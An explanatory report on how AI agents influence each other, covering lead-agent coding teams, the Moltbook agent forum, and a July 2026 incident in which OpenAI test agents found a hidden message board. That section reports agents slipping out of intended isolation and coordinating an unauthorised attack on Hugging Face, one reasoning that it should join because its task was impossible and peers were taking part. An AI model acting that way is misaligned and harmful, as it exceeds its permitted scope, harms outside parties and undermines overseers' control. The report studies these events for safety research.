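In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents with vague instructions repeated each other's work. In one case, two subagents both investigated current supply chains while a third studied the 2021 shortage of car chips. The two could not have copied each other, because neither could see the other's work, but they ran on the same model and had received similar instructions. Anthropic reduced the duplication by having the lead agent assign more specific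 tasks. It also let subagents save results in files instead of passing everything through the lead agent, so that fewer details would be lost.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first tried a team of agents without a lead. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. They held on to their claims for too long, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then arranged the agents in a tree of planners, which could create further planners, and workers, which carried out tasks without consulting each other.

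*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler without a lead agent. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and merged their changes into a shared repository. This worked well while there were many separate bugs to fix. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that different agents met different bugs. Rearranging the links between the agents would not have helped, because the shared task made them act alike.

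Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using agents that often managed large nested trees of subagents (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators could check only part of the analysis and found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time. They attribute these problems to the agents' poor judgement. The number of levels may also have contributed, since each level gives an agent another chance to leave something out, but the investigators did not compare the trees with a flatter team.

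### Who comments on whom on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities called submolts. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), many also work as personal assistants or coding agents elsewhere, and linking an agent to its human operator is optional. Most agents on the forum run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf.

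*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) both map the early network from public records. Each draws an arrow from every commenter to the post's author.

| | Price and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 8 February | 4 February |
| Replies to comments included | No | Yes |
| Agents in the network | 14,067 | 22,021 |
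| Most links held by one agent | 3,473 outgoing or 423 incoming | 16,879 in total |
| Links that ran both ways | 1.0% | 12.9% |
| Communities | 56 | 18 or 109, depending on the method |

The median agent in Li and colleagues' network had five links, close to the four of a cell on a square grid, but one agent was linked to roughly three quarters of the others. Two agents were 2.39 steps apart on average. The average would be about 74 steps on a wrapped square grid with the same number of agents.

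The agents with the most links were prolific commenters, but they were not necessarily influential. A commenter has presumably read the post and may have been influenced by it, but the post's author may never read the comment. Price and colleagues found no overlap between the 20 accounts that ranked highest for commenting and the 20 that ranked highest for attracting comments. One of the most prominent authors received comments from 288 agents and commented on the posts of only 12. Passaro and colleagues found that conventions were easiest to overturn at hubs, but their hubs both influenced their partners and responded to them. An attacker on Moltbook would probably gain more from a popular author's account than from one that posts thousands of comments.

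On a grid, every link runs both ways. Both studies found that few links on Moltbook did, but the figure from Li and colleagues (12.9%) is about 13 times that from Price and colleagues (1%). Much of the gap probably comes from replies. If one agent comments on another's post and the author replies, Li and colleagues count a two-way link, but Price and colleagues do not. The 12.9% corresponds to about 13,500 pairs of agents, and the 19,580 replies could account for most of them. The data used by Price and colleagues also included at most 100 comments per post, so their 1% is best read as a lower bound. By either measure, most agents reacted to posts without talking to each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also describes the early activity as closer to parallel reaction than to sustained conversation.

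Li and colleagues also found that an agent's neighbours were often linked to each other, about 670 times as often as in a random network with the same number of links. They compare this clustering with the close-knit circles of human social networks, but the giant commenter alone could produce much of it. If an agent has five neighbours, including that commenter, they form ten pairs, and the commenter would be linked to about three of the other four. About 30% of the pairs would then be linked even if no others were, compared with the average of 54% that the team measured.

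The communities in the network that Price and colleagues mapped were also fairly open. About 70% of links crossed from one community to another, and only about 30% stayed inside. Morris's condition therefore implies that a typical community could resist an option only if agents need more than 70% of their neighbours to have it before they adopt it.

Most accounts were active too briefly to have lasting neighbours. Nearly half posted or commented only once, and the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was about two and a half minutes.

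### How much of Moltbook was human

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in Moltbook's interactions. Ning Li (2026) disputes this in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, about 88 per account. Journalists at 404 Media reported that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

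Ning Li used the timing of agents' posts to estimate how many acted on their own. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every four hours or more to look at the site, so an autonomous agent should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

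These percentages are less certain than they look. An agent that wakes on schedule does not have to post every time. If it posts with probability $p$ at each waking, the measure comes to

$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

which is 0.71 for an agent that posts half the time. No person has intervened, yet the agent doesn't count as autonomous. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours during the period. If an agent's record has twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 hours, the measure is about 1.5, so a perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the shutdown. In the other direction, a person could easily schedule advertisements at regular intervals.

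After the shutdown, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, a much higher share than among authors overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing tended to have more attentive operators, though an operator who reconnects an agent quickly does not necessarily write its posts. A separate check found no link between irregular timing and promotional language.

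The claim that no humans were involved therefore cannot be defended, but how much of the activity they directed is unknown. The network maps probably largely reflect a handful of operators, since Ning Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the study's data. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

Human operators also make it harder to establish that agents herded. If one person gives 88 agents the same instructions, the agents may all write alike without reading each other's posts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traced much of the discussion on Moltbook to what was in each agent's context window, including the files that define its identity and behaviour. The context window can include both other agents' posts and instructions that thousands of agents share.

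### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented case of deployed agents influencing each other began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a place where they could leave messages for each other. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. By their count, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

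Each agent had to come across the board by itself, and participation did not spread from neighbour to neighbour. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours only 76 had. An infection would normally have sped up with plenty of people left to infect. The number of agents likely to look at the board probably limited how many took part. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

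The attack spread differently. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed that it worked and posted the method. Over the following hours, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, as hundreds dropped other projects to join.

A jump like this looks like a threshold cascade, but a single public message could also produce it. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For 97 of them, the reasons included learning about the program that would score their tasks. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. Agents could give several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classification closely. Still, some agents were clearly influenced by the others. One reasoned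 that the attack was outside its task, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

The board had hubs, even though any agent could read and write everything. One long-running agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random, and nine of them had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack itself. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators, probably because an outside process shut them down. The attack then subsided, but this does not show that it depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment.

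A convention also formed on the board, much as in the naming game. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Roughly eight hours after that, a third agent created one and a fourth explicitly copied it. By 13 July, 19,504 messages had used mailboxes. Unlike the two arbitrary words in the naming game, mailboxes had a practical advantage, and agents adopted them after seeing an example anywhere on the board.

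When some agents' working environments reset unexpectedly, one agent blamed a shortage of memory, but this theory lost support after others reported resets without any shortage. The agents also believed that the scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such check, but the belief lasted for days and motivated most of the large projects on the board, including the attack. The agents had drawn it from the same research paper and passed it on to newcomers. Contrary evidence was hard to obtain because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer. Correcting the error therefore required information from outside the group, like the public signal that can break an information cascade.

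About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, so shared habits may explain much of their cooperation. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. The investigators estimate that their records cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and they had to reconstruct the timing of individual actions.

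The agents also affected each other through the computers they shared. On 4 July, before this board existed, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage of an internal OpenAI server. An agent could have contributed to the overload or been disrupted by it without ever reading a message.

### Vehicles, drones and warehouse robots

Most vehicles and robots do not run on language models, but they have physical neighbours. A car must respond to the car in front, whoever owns it. In 1992, Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg modelled a road as a row of cells, each empty or holding one car. At each step, a car speeds up by one unit if it can, slows down if needed to avoid hitting the car ahead, sometimes slows by one more unit at random, and then moves. Jams form without any accident and travel backwards, because each car that brakes makes the car behind it brake. Influence runs mainly from front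 to back, unlike on an ordinary grid.

Neighbouring agents can interact in ways no engineer planned. In 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis honked at each other at night in a crowded San Francisco car park. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, and here the other vehicles were also Waymos. This was a local interaction between copies following the same rule, but not a cascade, because the cars responded to movement rather than to honking.

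Groups of drones can also coordinate locally. In 2018, Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 drones as a flock, and each drone adjusted its course to those around it. The drones in a light show, however, usually follow paths computed in advance. Because they can form a perfect pattern this way, an observer can't tell from the pattern whether drones are responding to each other.

Amazon's warehouse robots move between marked cells on the floor, much like agents on a grid. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four kinds of model that Amazon researchers trained to predict the robots' movements. The two most promising models both updated robots asynchronously. One considered only a single robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots, and the other represented the floor as a network of linked locations. This is good evidence that local structure helps to predict what a robot does next, but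 not that each robot decides for itself, because Amazon's software assigns the robots' tasks centrally.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a fleet can fail through a central service. The cut affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited longer for an answer and added to the congestion.

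Suppose remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, no car waits long, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. A car that sends a request at that point waits six minutes, even if every car near it is moving normally. As in the shared energy reserve, the failure begins when total demand exceeds capacity. The local network then matters too, because a car stopped at a junction blocks the vehicles behind it.

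Waymo said that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and that it planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. That would reduce demand on the service. Better spacing between the cars would not have prevented the backlog.

### How far each setting resembles a grid

| | Ordinary grid | Team with a lead | Moltbook | July message board | Vehicles and robots |
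|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | The same for all, usually 4 or 8 | One per subagent, several for the lead | Median 5, maximum 16,879 | Potentially everyone on the board | A few nearby machines |
| Hubs | None | The lead | Prolific commenters and popular authors | Coordinating agents | None locally, but often a central service |
| Direction of links | Both ways | Tasks go out, results come back | Mostly one way | Public posts, with many direct replies | On roads, mainly front to back |
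| Persistence of partners | Permanent | One task | Mostly a single contact | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes |
| Broadcast channels | None | Instructions to a whole batch | The feed of new posts | The board itself | Software updates, fleet-wide commands |
| Shared resources | None | Files, code, computing budget | Space and attention in the feed | Servers, stolen credentials | Road or floor space, remote staff |
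| Timing | All at once or one at a time | In batches | Scheduled wake-ups and human prompts | Continuous and uncoordinated | Continuous |
| Memory | None, or a fixed number of rounds | Separate for each subagent, plus saved files | Files loaded when the agent wakes | Long individual records, plus notes on the board | Recent sensor data and stored maps |

A grid with asynchronous updating is a reasonable model of warehouse robots that avoid each other, or of cars in a queue if influence also runs only one way. It would suit a flock of drones less well, because drones keep changing neighbours and move in three dimensions.

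Simulations of work teams need a star or tree network. A grid would add links between subagents that cannot communicate in a team of six, and it would hide the lead agent's ability to mislead all of them at once. Moltbook needs a network with one-way links, very unequal degrees and partners that keep changing. The links should run from the author of a post to the agents that read it, roughly the reverse of their direction in the published maps. They would still partly reflect Moltbook's feed. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents happened because one of them discovered a new post, so a change to the feed could quickly change the network.

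For some channels, no rule about neighbours is enough. A message that everyone can read acts more like the bias $h$ in the Ising model than like a neighbour, except that it can appear suddenly. Adding it to the formula gives

$$P(\text{join}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(h+Jk+Gb)}}$$

where $b$ is 1 once the message is public and 0 before, and $G$ is the strength of its effect. Suppose that agents ignore each other completely, so $J = 0$. With $h = -0.69$ and $G = 1.8$, the share that joins rises from 20% to 90% when the message appears. This matches the jump in participation on the July board, so that jump alone does not show that the agents copied each other.

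Representing the board as an extra agent linked to all the others would hide the fact that the board keeps every message for whoever looks later, whereas an agent can change its mind or fail to pass something on. A shared resource, such as remote staff or a server, is harder still to represent as a link. It needs a capacity and a queue, because the effect of one more request depends on how many others are waiting.

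### Simulating an observed network

It is better to measure how agents respond and then simulate them on the real links between them than to choose between a grid and another tidy network. Passaro and colleagues based their simulations on measured responses but used artificial networks. They conclude that assessing the safety of deployed agents will require mapping who interacts with whom.

For a real system, the measurement would have to use the agents' actual prompts, tools and memory. A researcher could take a record of an agent's context just before it acted, remove one message, and query the model many times with and without it. The difference in the model's responses is the effect of that message in that situation. The researcher would need to repeat this for agents with few and many contacts, because Baumann and Starnini found that the effect of a given fraction of contacts sharing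 depended on how many contacts an agent had. Removing all messages from other agents would show how much of the behaviour comes from bias or common instructions.

The simulation would also need activity records from a deployed system, to replace its assumption about how often each agent interacts with counts. In the main runs by Passaro and colleagues, the program picked a link at random, so the average hub took part in 12.6 times as many encounters as the average low-degree agent. In a second set, it picked an agent and then one of that agent's neighbours, which should lower the ratio to about 5 on the same hub-heavy network. The reversals in which word won appeared under both rules, but an attacker's advantage from controlling hubs depends on how often the hubs interact.

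Reshuffling links can prevent an agreement that agents could reach with fixed neighbours. A simulation of Moltbook that treated every link from the first week as permanent would turn thousands of single comments into lasting relationships. It should instead replay the contacts in order, with new accounts joining and old ones becoming inactive.

A good test would be to fit the simulation to one period and see whether it predicts the next better than a version in which agents respond only to public messages and their own instructions. Success would not fully establish that agents influence each other, because agents with similar instructions may become linked by seeking out the same posts. A company that runs such a system could settle the question by hiding some messages from a random half of their readers and comparing the two halves.

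Outside researchers rarely have the data for any of this. Moltbook's public records show who commented on a post but not who read it and stayed silent, so a network built from comments omits every case in which a message had no visible effect. This tends to exaggerate how persuasive messages are. The records also give vote totals without the voters' identities, and they leave out each agent's full prompt and any private contact between operators.

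The July board has much richer records. Transcripts show what agents read, reasoned and did next, so a researcher could identify the messages each agent saw before it joined the attack. But the attack happened only once, so researchers would have to run the models again to find out how often the same agents would do the same thing. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to do this in similar situations, with complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing an incident. In this case, Wijk and colleagues could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the research model behind the other 95%. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to that model either.
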